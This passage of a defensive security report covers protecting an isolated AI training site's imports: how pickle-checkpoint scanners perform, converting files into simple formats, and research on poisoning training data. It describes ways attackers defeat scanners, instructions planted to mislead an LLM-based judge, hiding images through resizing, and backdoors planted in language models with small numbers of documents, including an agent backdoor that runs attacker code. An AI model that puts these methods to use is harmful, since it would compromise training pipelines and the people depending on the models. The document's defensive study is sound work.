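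Generating the lists took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing them added a median of 0.42 milliseconds to loading a model. Someone has to regenerate the lists when a library changes, and five of the 16 libraries needed small manual edits before the analysis would work. An attacker might also be able to do harm using only permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not rule one out.

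### DITTO: following the file without running it

DITTO first lets the normal loading software find the pickle program, because a checkpoint is often an archive with the program somewhere inside, and attackers have packed files in ways that the loading software can read but the scanners can't. DITTO then intercepts the program and steps through it. When it reaches a potentially dangerous import, call or change to an existing object, it records the step and puts a placeholder on the stack.

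The full record averages 2,995 steps per file, so DITTO keeps only the suspicious steps and those they depend on, cutting the average to 404. It sends these to a language model, which judges whether they look like ordinary model rebuilding or an attack. In one real malicious file, DITTO reduced 258 steps to two, one that imported `eval`, a function similar to `exec`, and one that called it on a piece of the attacker's code.

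For a guard, the language model is the weak part of this design. Qin and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash through an outside company's service. An isolated site couldn't reach that service from the high side, but it could run its own copy of an open-weight model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of 92 malicious files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. Some verdicts also contradicted the reasoning that came with them.

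The attacker also writes part of what the language model reads, and could include instructions meant to mislead it. Qin and colleagues report a preliminary test in which DITTO still caught such an attack, but this is weak evidence that it would catch an attacker who can practise on the same open model. The record of suspicious steps doesn't depend on the language model's opinion, so a site could use DITTO to produce that record and have a person or a fixed rule make the decision.

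### How the tools performed

*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) reports a third set of tests. The F1 score is a common measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number. Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, object that it covers only the files on which a scanner reaches a verdict. They built 170 artificial files and grouped near-copies together, which left 145 distinct cases: 70 malicious, 65 harmless and 10 damaged files that they didn't classify.

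The table counts missed attacks and false alarms only among files that received a verdict. For the two restricted loaders, a false alarm is a harmless model that failed to load or work. The times come from different computers, so they are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Tool | Missed attacks | False alarms | No verdict | Typical time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues, 336 files | ModelScan | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 | None reported | Not reported |
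| | ModelTracer | 40 of 84 | 0 of 252 | None reported | Not reported |
| | Weights-only loader | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 | None | Not reported |
| | PickleBall | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 | None | 0.42 ms added to loading |
| Qin and colleagues, 1,051 files | ModelScan | 8.4% | 4.9% | 218 | 0.16 s |
| | PickleScan | 0% | 28.7% | 18 | 0.21 s |
| | Fickling | 1.2% | 99.5% | 12 | 0.25 s |
| | DITTO | 0% | 0.7% | 0 | 4.2 s |
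| Lan and colleagues, 145 cases | ModelScan | 0 of 22 | 0 of 45 | 78 | 14.3 s |
| | ModelAudit | 0 of 70 | 60 of 65 | 0 | 0.96 s |
| | Fickling | 0 of 60 | 50 of 50 | 25 | 0.06 s |

DITTO has the best figures, but it was tested on favorable data. Qin and colleagues took 715 of the 1,051 files from the same study of scanner weaknesses that guided DITTO's design. Most of the malicious files came from the PickleBall collection, which included 82 of its 84 malicious files because earlier scanners had found them on Hugging Face. Neither test includes malicious models that no scanner has noticed.

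Some of the false alarms are partly due to differing definitions. ModelAudit and Fickling warn about any file that can run code, while Lan and colleagues count a file as malicious only if it does harm. A cautious site might agree with the warning. But a scanner that flags almost every harmless file gives the guard little basis for distinguishing between flagged files, and the site could get nearly the same result by refusing pickle altogether.

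### When a scanner gives no answer

In tests by Lan and colleagues, ModelScan had a perfect F1 score but returned a verdict on fewer than half of the cases. The 78 cases it didn't finish included 48 of the 70 malicious ones, so a guard that treated "no threat reported" as a pass would have admitted those 48.

Scanners fail less often on real files, but the failures are not random. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan missed none of the malicious files it managed to scan, but at least seven of the 18 files it couldn't scan were malicious files that Qin and colleagues had packed in ways known to defeat scanners. ModelScan passed seven malicious files as safe, and the published rates imply that it gave no verdict on another nine. A guard that relied on ModelScan and let unscanned files through would therefore have admitted 16 of the 92 malicious files.

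GCSB's manual already has the right rule, to block whatever the guard can't inspect. For pickle files, that rule has to cover scanner crashes, timeouts, unsupported formats and partial scans. The guard should release a file only when the scanner reports that it finished and found nothing. An error message is itself a reason for suspicion, because attackers can cause one on purpose.

A longer time limit probably wouldn't let many more scans finish. Lan and colleagues gave ModelScan 60 seconds per file, and 95% of its runs ended within about 16 seconds, so timeouts can explain only a few of the unfinished scans.

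A second scanner is useful for files that ModelScan doesn't finish only if it can clear harmless files as well as catch malicious ones. ModelAudit and Fickling each caught all 48 malicious cases that ModelScan hadn't finished. But ModelAudit also flagged all 20 of the harmless ones, so using it as the fallback would have given the same result as refusing every unfinished file.

People can review a handful of files by hand. When Hugging Face's scanner warned about a popular flair model, Kellas and colleagues established that it was harmless by reading its operations and then the library's source code. They describe this as too much work for every user to repeat for every model, although an isolated site that imports a few checkpoints a month could manage it.

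### What refusal would cost

The number of harmless models lost by blocking unscanned files depends heavily on the scanner. In the test by Qin and colleagues, this block would have removed at most 11 of the 959 harmless models with PickleScan, but about 209, or more than a fifth, with ModelScan. PickleScan's false alarms were a much larger problem than its unscanned files, since it flagged 28.7% of the harmless files it scanned.

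The restricted weights-only loader refused 95 harmless models, but all of them came from four libraries: flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO. The loader accepted every model from the other 12. Kellas and colleagues had also chosen libraries with custom model classes, which are the hardest case for a restricted loader. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had at least one model that the loader would refuse. PickleBall recovered 46 of the 95 refused models, though it also blocked two speech models that the weights-only loader had accepted.

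A site could also refuse pickle entirely. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The 929 included some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. The earlier count included old repositories and the later one didn't, so the difference doesn't measure a one-year fall in pickle's share. The figures do suggest that new models mostly use other formats while many old pickle files remain in use.

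Many of those repositories also offer the same model in safetensors. In March 2025, repositories with pickle files had about 2.1 billion downloads a month, of which only about 400 million were from repositories with no safer format. Pickle is even easier to avoid with large language models, since Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all came out in safetensors. People who adapt such models sometimes add a pickle file of training settings, but a site can usually drop it. A site that trains language models could probably ban pickle and lose little beyond some older research models and a few specialised tools.

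### Where scanning still helps

The argument for scanning is that it is fast and stops careless attackers. ModelScan caught 75 of the 84 malicious files in the PickleBall tests, and in Qin and colleagues' tests it took a fifth of a second per file. Digregorio and colleagues cite a study that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring Hugging Face. A site that needs an old checkpoint has good reason to scan it before doing anything else with it, and a detection is also a reason to be wary of the source.

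But a state attacker can download the same scanners and keep changing a file until it passes them all. In a similar test, Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in the supposedly safe loading modes of two other tools, Keras and Skops. Each flaw let a model file run code, and Hugging Face's scanners did not stop files that exploited them. Both tools store a model's structure as JSON, which many people assume is harmless, but their loaders imported and called functions that the JSON named. When the researchers reported the third Keras flaw, Google's security team told them not to rely on Keras's safe mode as a security boundary.

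A restricted loader can have such flaws too, so a site that must accept a pickle checkpoint should open it with the loader on a disposable machine in the staging area, with no network connection. The site should then send on only the numbers, in safetensors format, and destroy the original, so that no program on the high side has to read a pickle file.

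## Transformation: rebuilding data in a simpler format

Opening a pickle checkpoint on a disposable machine and forwarding only its numbers is one example of transformation. A transforming system discards the original file and writes new bytes of its own, so unlike a scanner, it doesn't have to judge whether the file is dangerous. This method suits AI sites unusually well because a training program turns images into pixel values and text into numbers before it does anything else, whereas someone who imports an office document usually needs a working document. A site can do that conversion on the low side and import the result.

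### The UK import pattern

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the method in a design pattern for safely importing data. Vendors have built products around it, but the NCSC is now phasing it out in favour of new patterns, as Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports.

Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from a company that sells file-cleaning software, reduces the pattern to three recommendations: turn complex formats into simple ones, verify the syntax and semantics of the simple version, and prevent active code such as macros from running on the destination system. For a PDF of a scientific paper, the steps would be roughly these:

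1. A machine on the low side opens the PDF and extracts its text. PDF readers are large programs with many bugs, so the design has to allow for a malicious file taking over this machine.
2. The machine writes the text into a simple structure, such as a title field followed by a list of paragraphs. It treats anything embedded in the PDF the same way and drops whatever it can't extract.
3. The structure crosses a one-way link.
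4. A verifier checks the syntax (for example, that each field matches its stated length) and the semantics (that the receiving program can handle the values). It rejects anything that fails.
5. The high side uses the simple version or builds a new PDF from it. The original never crosses.

Even an attacker who completely controls the extraction machine can send only data that fits the simple structure, because the verifier stops everything else. The high side's safety therefore depends mostly on the verifier, which can be small because the format is simple.

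The NCSC also has a set of 13 security principles for cross-domain solutions, and Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) matches them to the company's products. One principle recommends using hardware to check the structure of simple data. Everfox does this check during the crossing, on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. The chip runs no software that a malformed file could exploit, though a mistake in the circuit design could still let bad data through. In the first version of the device, changing the circuits required physical access. The second version has a cryptographically protected management interface, which is more convenient but gives attackers another target.

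### Content disarm and wrapping

Vendors use similar language to sell several related techniques. OPSWAT defines content disarm and reconstruction as a family of technologies that remove embedded objects and exploits from a file while keeping it usable. A typical product takes in a Word document and returns a Word document without the macros. According to Everfox's *Stop Trojan Horse Attacks*, such products remove all executable code without judging whether it is harmful, but most miss kinds of unsafe data they don't already recognize. Everfox has a reason to say this because it sells a stricter alternative, but the weakness does follow from the design. The output is as complex as the input, so an independent verifier has nothing simple to check, and the high side has to trust the cleaning software.

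The name "content disarm and reconstruction" isn't enough to tell a buyer how a product works, because Everfox also uses it for its own system, which does pass a simple structure through a hardware verifier. Deep Secure (2020) describes a government portal that calls a cloud service to extract the information from each citizen's upload, verify it, discard the original and build a new file in the same format. This is close to the NCSC pattern, but because the work happens in a cloud service, a buyer would need to ask what separates the extraction from the rebuilding.

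Glasswall's design also uses a simple intermediate format. Its software breaks a document into components and writes them out as XML, hardware checks the XML, and software on the high side converts it back to the original format. The hardware can confirm that the XML is well formed, but the XML still describes the internal parts of a PDF or Word file, so how much safer the rebuilt file is depends on which parts the software left out. Glasswall's engine also repairs invalid structures, which Bratus, drawing on SafeDocs, warns against. A training site can avoid most of this uncertainty by not rebuilding the original file.

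Wrapping changes even less. It encodes a file for transit and restores it, byte for byte, on the other side. Base64, for example, writes every three bytes as four characters from a set of 64. A guard can confirm that a base64 text contains only those characters, but malware encoded in base64 also passes this check. Wrapping helps prevent machines along the route from opening the file by accident. Glasswall notes that some government departments use it to carry complex files through a gateway to a place where they unwrap and check them, relying on detection tools. Without a further step after unwrapping, the high side imports the original file unchanged.

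### Converting a checkpoint

Once a restricted loader has opened a pickle checkpoint on the disposable machine, a short program collects each tensor and its name from the loaded object and writes them all to a new safetensors file. The guard can then make the size checks described earlier without having to parse pickle.

The new file contains the same numbers, bit for bit, so the conversion doesn't affect the model's accuracy. However, many language models use one table of word vectors for both input and output, and a pickle file can record this as two names for a single tensor. Safetensors can't, because each tensor has to start where the previous one ended. The converter can either store the table twice, which adds 2.1 GB for a table of 128,000 by 8,192 values in BF16, or drop one of the names, in which case the program on the high side has to restore the link.

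A checkpoint saved during training also contains optimizer state. Adam stores two extra numbers per parameter in tensors, which are transferred the same way as the other tensors. The step count and learning rate are single values that fit in a small JSON file with a fixed list of fields. The converter discards any other Python object. If the model's architecture is defined only in a Python class, the site has to obtain that code separately and review it as code.

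### Reducing pages to text, and text to numbers

A web page is fairly easy to reduce to text. The extraction program removes the scripts, styling and menus and keeps the paragraphs. PDFs are harder because the format mainly records where each character goes on the page, so the program has to guess the reading order. On a two-column page, it may join part of a sentence from one column to part of a sentence from the other. Tables and formulas often come out damaged.

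A PDF can also contain text that readers can't see, such as white letters on a white background. Ordinary extraction includes this text, so an attacker could use it to add words to the corpus that a person checking the PDF would miss. The site could instead render each page as an image and run character recognition on it. This extracts the text a person would see, but it takes much more computing and introduces its own mistakes.

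The result is plain text, which gives a guard little to check. A site can go one step further and run the tokenizer on the low side, so that only token numbers cross. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, numbered from 0 to 50,256. Its tokenizer turns "Hello, world!" into four numbers, and the last entry in the vocabulary marks the end of a document. A simple file format could put the count first and the numbers after it:

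```
5    15496  11  995  0  50256
```

If the count takes 8 bytes and each number takes 2, the file has to be 8 + 5 × 2 = 18 bytes long. The guard rejects a file of any other length. It then checks that every number is below 50,257. GCSB (2025) calls this kind of test a data range check. The model holds a table with one row per vocabulary entry and uses each token number to find a row. Two bytes can hold any number up to 65,535, so an attacker could send 60,000, which has no row. A program that doesn't check the number itself might then read memory beyond the table.

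The guard can also require the end marker to appear only in the last position. Vocabularies for chat models reserve other numbers, for example to mark where a user's turn begins. If a web page contained the written form of such a marker, a badly configured tokenizer would convert it into the reserved number. The guard can refuse all of these chat-model numbers in web text.

The checks take little compute. At two bytes per token, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would occupy 30 TB, and a processor that makes a billion comparisons a second would check them all in a little over four hours, not counting the time to read them. Vocabularies with more than 65,536 entries need more than two bytes per token, and at four bytes the corpus would occupy 60 TB.

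The benefit over plain text is modest. The high side no longer has to run a tokenizer on untrusted text, but a tokenizer is a much smaller target than a PDF reader. In exchange, the site has to choose its vocabulary before the import. If its researchers later want a different one, they have to import the corpus again or convert the numbers back to text. GPT-2's tokenizer allows that conversion without loss, but some others alter spacing or unusual characters when they encode text.

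GPT-2's token numbers convert back to the original text exactly, so tokenizing on its own is a kind of wrapping. If the site tokenized the raw source of a web page, turned the numbers back into text on the high side and opened the result in a browser, every script on the page would still be there. The extraction step has to come before tokenizing, and the high side should use the numbers only as tokens.

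The guard also can't check whether the numbers stand for the right words. If a malicious tokenizer on the low side swapped "increase" and "decrease", as in the earlier example, every number would still be in range. The high side can test for this by converting samples back to text with its own copy of the vocabulary and comparing them with text from a separate extraction.

### Images and video

A decoded image is a grid of pixels, usually with one byte each for red, green and blue. An image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels therefore takes up 6,220,800 bytes. The guard reads the width and height, calculates the expected size, and compares it with the file's length. It doesn't need to check the range of the pixel values, because every value from 0 to 255 is a valid brightness. The high side then doesn't need to decode the original JPEG, PNG or video formats, so flaws in those decoders can harm only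 the low side.

The attacker may still control the bytes of the rebuilt file. Intersec (2018) describes a PNG image constructed so that it can also be read as a CSV file, a plain-text table. If someone opens it that way, a formula inside can run the attacker's code. Decoding removes the comments and labels in a PNG file, which are convenient places to hide text. But PNG stores pixel values exactly, so an attacker who chooses the colours also chooses the bytes of the raw file. Resizing the image changes many of those bytes. It is also sensible for the high side to open these files only in the program that reads pixels, and to take the file type from the guard's record, ignoring any file name the sender gave.

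Decoding an hour of video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 30 frames a second produces about 672 GB of raw data, some 300 times the 2.25 GB it takes up when compressed at 5 megabits a second. The site could compress the video again on the high side, which saves storage and still gives the guard simple pixels to check, but the link has to carry the full 672 GB. Compressing it on the low side instead means the link carries far less, but the guard then has to verify a compressed video format, and an attacker who controls the converter can write a malicious file in that format.

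Many training runs need much less than the full video. One frame a second at 256 by 256 pixels takes up about 0.7 GB an hour uncompressed, less than the compressed original. A site that knows which resolution and frame rate it will train on can therefore import raw pixels at a manageable size. As with the vocabulary, it has to decide in advance, and training a later model on sharper images will require a new import.

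Resizing also lets an attacker hide one image inside another. Suppose the converter shrinks a 1,024-pixel-wide image to 256 pixels by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction. Only one pixel in sixteen remains, and an attacker who knows the rule can hide a different picture in those pixels. A person looking at the original would see one image while the model trained on another. Averaging neighbouring pixels makes this much harder. Whichever method the converter uses, reviewers should look at the converted version, as they should for PDFs with invisible text.

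### The converter as a target

One objection is that the site has moved the danger to the converter, which opens untrusted files all day. Hugging Face's conversion service, for example, loaded pickle checkpoints that users pointed it to, and a bot offered the safetensors version to the model's owner. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious checkpoint could run code on the service and steal the bot's credentials. The attacker could then propose altered weights to any model on Hugging Face under the bot's name and tamper with other models that passed through the service.

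PyTorch has since made the weights-only loader its default, so a converter that uses the default settings now rejects a file that calls a function outside the permitted list. Fewer new models need converting because most now come in other formats. The weights-only loader could still have flaws, as could any of the many decoders that a converter for PDFs or video needs.

Everfox proposes dividing the work between two machines. An attacker may compromise the machine that extracts the information, but that machine has no connection to the protected network. The attacker still has to break into the machine that builds the new file, which has a simpler job and reads only simple data. This protects the network from a takeover, but it doesn't protect the data. Nexor's *Secure Delivery of a Payload* points out that an attacker who controls the receiving machine can interfere with what it passes on.

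Control of the converter gives an attacker little extra power over a malicious checkpoint they wrote themselves, because they could have put any numbers in it from the start. HiddenLayer's attack was serious because it reached other people's models. The remedy is to convert each checkpoint on a fresh machine that holds no credentials. Everfox's appliance can start a separate process for each item and clear its memory afterwards, in line with an NCSC principle about resetting after use. However, a new process is weaker protection than a new machine if the attacker has broken into the operating system.

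A site can't start a separate machine to convert each of several billion web pages, but it could start one for each of FineWeb's roughly 20,000 files, which hold about 750 million tokens each. A malicious page that compromised its converter could then alter the rest of that file. This would help an attacker poison the data, but the file is a small part of the corpus.

The site can also convert checkpoints and token numbers twice, with two programs that share as little code as possible, and have the guard compare the results. Both conversions are exact, so any difference means an error or an attack. To avoid detection, an attacker would need to compromise both programs and make them produce the same false output. This works less well for PDFs, because two extraction programs will often output the text in different orders even when neither is compromised.

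Transformation also hides attacks from the site's defenders. Everfox's extraction software is designed not to look for malicious content. It can log every file or only the failures, and if it can't extract or rebuild a file as expected, Everfox treats that as a possible sign of an attack. But if a PDF contains an exploit that fails, the file may come through as clean text, and even a full log would list it as an ordinary success. Scanning the originals on the low side is therefore still worthwhile.

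### Signatures, records and quality

A publisher's digital signature covers the exact bytes of the original file and won't match after conversion, so the site can check it beforehand. MITRE's *Secure Deserialization* also recommends checking the signature first, because inspecting the contents of serialized data can require loading it, which may run the attacker's code. After the conversion, the site can sign a record containing the hashes of both files and the converter version. If the site keeps the original on the low side, anyone who doubts the result can repeat the conversion. The site also needs the original to recover a formula that the text extraction garbled or to convert again at a higher resolution.

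Rebuilding reduces the quality of some data more than others. Checkpoints lose nothing. Decoding an image loses nothing that the training program would have kept, because that program would have decoded it anyway, but resizing and repeated compression lose detail. PDFs probably lose the most, especially scientific and technical ones, which may be imported for their tables and formulas. A site could send those documents through a separate route that keeps page images alongside the text.

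Public evidence about rebuilding large volumes of files comes mainly from vendors. Glasswall reports that it moved terabytes of files from an isolated network into a secure one for a UK government agency within days, and that the agency had "complete confidence" in the result. Glasswall doesn't give the number of files that failed or describe an independent test, so its account suggests that terabyte imports are feasible but is weak evidence about how many attacks got through.

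### Which harms transformation removes

Transformation is the best protection a guard can offer against data files that exploit bugs in the programs that read them. The high side no longer runs those programs, so an attacker who finds a new flaw in a PDF reader gains control of only a disposable machine on the low side. Converting a checkpoint to safetensors also prevents it from running code, because a safetensors file contains plain numbers and no instructions.

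Removing the code from compiled kernels, packages and container images during transformation would leave nothing worth importing. A site can compile a package from source instead of accepting someone else's machine code, but any malicious code in the source will end up in the compiled program.

Transformation does almost nothing against imports that change what a model learns, because it replaces the format but keeps the information. In a poisoned web page, the attack is part of that information. A false statement is still false after conversion to token numbers, and backdoored weights keep their backdoor when the converter copies them bit for bit. Resizing may blur a pattern that an attacker hid in an image, but an attacker who knows the final resolution can design the pattern to survive.

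## Searching training data for poisoned content

Poisoned content survives transformation, so a guard can stop it only by checking what the data means. Guards already run some checks of this kind on ordinary traffic, using word lists, field rules and human reviewers.

The guard blocks or sets aside any message that contains a term from a word list, such as a code name or classification marking. Word lists work best on exports, because the owner of a secret knows which words would reveal it. Field rules test whether values are plausible together. For example, a guard could reject a report that places a ship on dry land. A human reviews whatever the automatic checks can't settle.

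These checks all depend on something being visibly wrong with the message. A poisoned document can be a valid text file with ordinary sentences and no code. Suppose an attacker wants a model to recommend a certain company whenever a user mentions a certain town. Each planted page could be a dull article that mentions both. None of its words would be on a guard's word list, plain text has no fields to check, and a reviewer would have no reason to object. The page does harm only when a model trains on it along with enough others like it.

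### How few documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training corpus. That would make large models hard to poison, since 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus is 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran each setup three times, for a total of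 72 models.

The attack made a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger, which Anthropic reports was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team tested each model on 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not work reliably at any size.

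The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this did not weaken the attack. Its 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the corpus. In FineWeb, that many tokens would make up about one in 36 million, although Souly and colleagues did not test a corpus that large.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

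Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened it. An ordinary quality filter would also probably discard many documents that end in random tokens. The 250 documents have to be in the corpus when training starts, so an attacker might have to plant many more to get that many past the filter.

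### Getting poison in and keeping it there

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many web pages an attacker would have to target to get a given number of poisoned pages into a training corpus. The researchers used saved copies of pages to simulate planting text in public comment sections, where anyone can add to someone else's page. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept the planted comment on 71.9% of those, and the usual language and quality filters passed 5.5% of the pages that remained. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to target about 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting, but their estimate leaves out any spam controls that don't show up in a saved page.

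They also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, it raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean conversations then cut the shift to 2.6 points. The effect faded more in larger models.

A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. The team gave the largest agent 32 attempts at each prompt. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, it issued the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and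 on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. Both figures were higher for larger models.

The difference may come from what each team planted. Training on clean conversations could easily shift a model's general opinion about two companies, but it would probably do little to remove a rule about a trigger that never appears in those conversations. Neither study can settle what happens in the largest models, since 4 billion parameters is less than half a percent of the size of Kimi K2.5.

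Hu and colleagues also used about 500,000 poisoned documents for their main result, far more than Souly and colleagues used. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So 250 documents may not be enough for every behaviour an attacker might want. But the poisoned documents in this experiment were mostly ordinary prose, which is harder to filter than gibberish. Even a 1.4% rate could matter for an agent that handles thousands of tasks.

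### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some poisoned data has no suspicious meaning. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait by training on data seemingly unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers, and the student began to name cats as its favourite animal.

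A guard could verify such a file completely, including the range of every number, and still let the trait through. Word-list screening and manual review would not catch it either, because the file is just a list of numbers.

In the original work, a trait passed from the teacher model to the student only when both came from the same base model, meaning the model before anyone adapted it. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Owls* that a preference for owls passed between models with a shared base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes this to a direction in the teacher's internal values that corresponds to the trait and slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same internals can match those numbers by shifting in the same direction, but that shift fits the numbers less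 well in a different model.

Later experiments found that a shared base model strengthens transfer but isn't always required. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between small models even when teacher and student had different starting weights, training data or architecture. With number data, this transfer was usually much weaker than when the two shared a model. Among the students that clearly picked up the preference, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student shared a model, and 0.8 when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers,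 and a Llama student did so in a few percent.

The traits can also be more serious than a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and never to prompts with male names, so it had picked up part of the backdoor. Some of their results were stronger when the student had access to the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which an ordinary text file doesn't include. But the ability to count letters passed through plain written answers to unrelated questions, raising the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

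A training site's risk depends on where its model's starting weights come from. A model built from random starting weights has no base in common with an outside teacher. But if the site fine-tunes a downloaded open-weight model, an attacker can download the same model and use it as the teacher. The site should therefore find out which model wrote any machine-generated data and refuse data from models related to the one it is training. This would remove the strongest known form of the effect with number data, but not the version that works through ordinary language.

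### Filters against poison that looks ordinary

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data made up of short, harmless-looking answers to everyday questions. Training on it gave models from several families a favourable attitude towards a chosen politician, religion or country. The researchers tried to remove the poison with two filters. One compared word frequencies with those in normal data, and the other had a language model judge each answer. Both caught every example of a standard backdoor that relies on an odd inserted word, but neither caught more than 6% of the new poison, even after the researchers described the attack and its target to the judge. The basic versions of the filters also flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean answers, so a flag was almost no evidence that an answer was poisoned.

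The researchers also trained a classifier on real samples of the poison, which no ordinary defender would have, and it stopped one attack out of four. Having another model rewrite every answer helped somewhat. A GPT-4.1 mini model trained on the pro-Reagan data named Reagan in 78% of its answers when the researchers deleted a random tenth of the data, and in 24% after the rewriting. For GPT-4.1 and the United Kingdom, the figure fell only from 50% to 44%.

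This attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, and most of the tests used datasets that were entirely poisoned. Someone who publishes a fine-tuning dataset could use it, but planting a few hundred pages in a web corpus wouldn't poison a large enough share of the data.

Smaller amounts of poison are also hard to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on fine-tuning data that was about 2% poisoned. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, although the researchers had set the detectors to flag 2% of the data.

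Detectors do worse once an attacker adapts to them. *CleanBase* (2026) presents a detector for databases that a model consults while answering questions. It relies on the similarity between malicious documents written for the same purpose. When the researchers made those documents less alike, the detector missed 20% of them if the attacker had no inside knowledge of the system, and 96% if the attacker did. A training corpus is a different target, but someone planting web pages can also vary the wording. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image-text pairs that compares several rankings of suspicious examples. It still had some failures when tested against adaptive attackers, and it raised false alarms on clean data.

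### What a filter would have to achieve

Suppose a site imports a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. Its filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones, which is much better than the results above. The filter holds back 225 poisoned documents and a million clean ones. At a minute each, reviewing them takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight person-years. Only about one in 4,400 flagged documents is poisoned, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that people get worse at this kind of review as the volume grows.

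The site could instead discard everything the filter flags, since losing 0.1% of its pages would hardly harm the corpus. It could even accept a false alarm rate of 5% to catch more poison. But nobody would learn of the attack. Spot checks wouldn't help much, since a sample of 4,000 flagged documents would contain about one that was poisoned.

The filter misses only 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant more.

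| Poisoned documents planted | Number that pass a 90% filter | Catch rate needed to let through fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | Over 60% |
| 2,500 | 250 | Over 96% |
| 25,000 | 2,500 | Over 99.6% |

Even 100 is not a safe limit, because it comes from tests of a few simple backdoors. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all the poison. The SL5 draft standard requires sites to screen for adversarial content, but a site that complied by using any of these filters could still train on well-disguised poison.

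A filter does make the attack harder. At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 1.9 million pages to get 2,500 documents to the filter, ten times as many pages as for 250 documents. Website operators are more likely to notice a campaign that large. An attacker who runs popular websites or publishes a dataset avoids this difficulty, because they can add as many documents as they like.

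### Choosing and recording sources

The site can also reduce how many people can write to its corpus. Comments are an easy place to start, since dropping every page that has them would remove only about 3.4% of pages, and removing just the comments would lose even less. Graf and colleagues suggest doing this during text extraction, which a site would run on the low side anyway.

Accepting text only from trusted publishers would be much stricter, but the site would lose most of its text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies all of the FineWeb corpus and 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, another large corpus. Even a well-known source isn't necessarily safe. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

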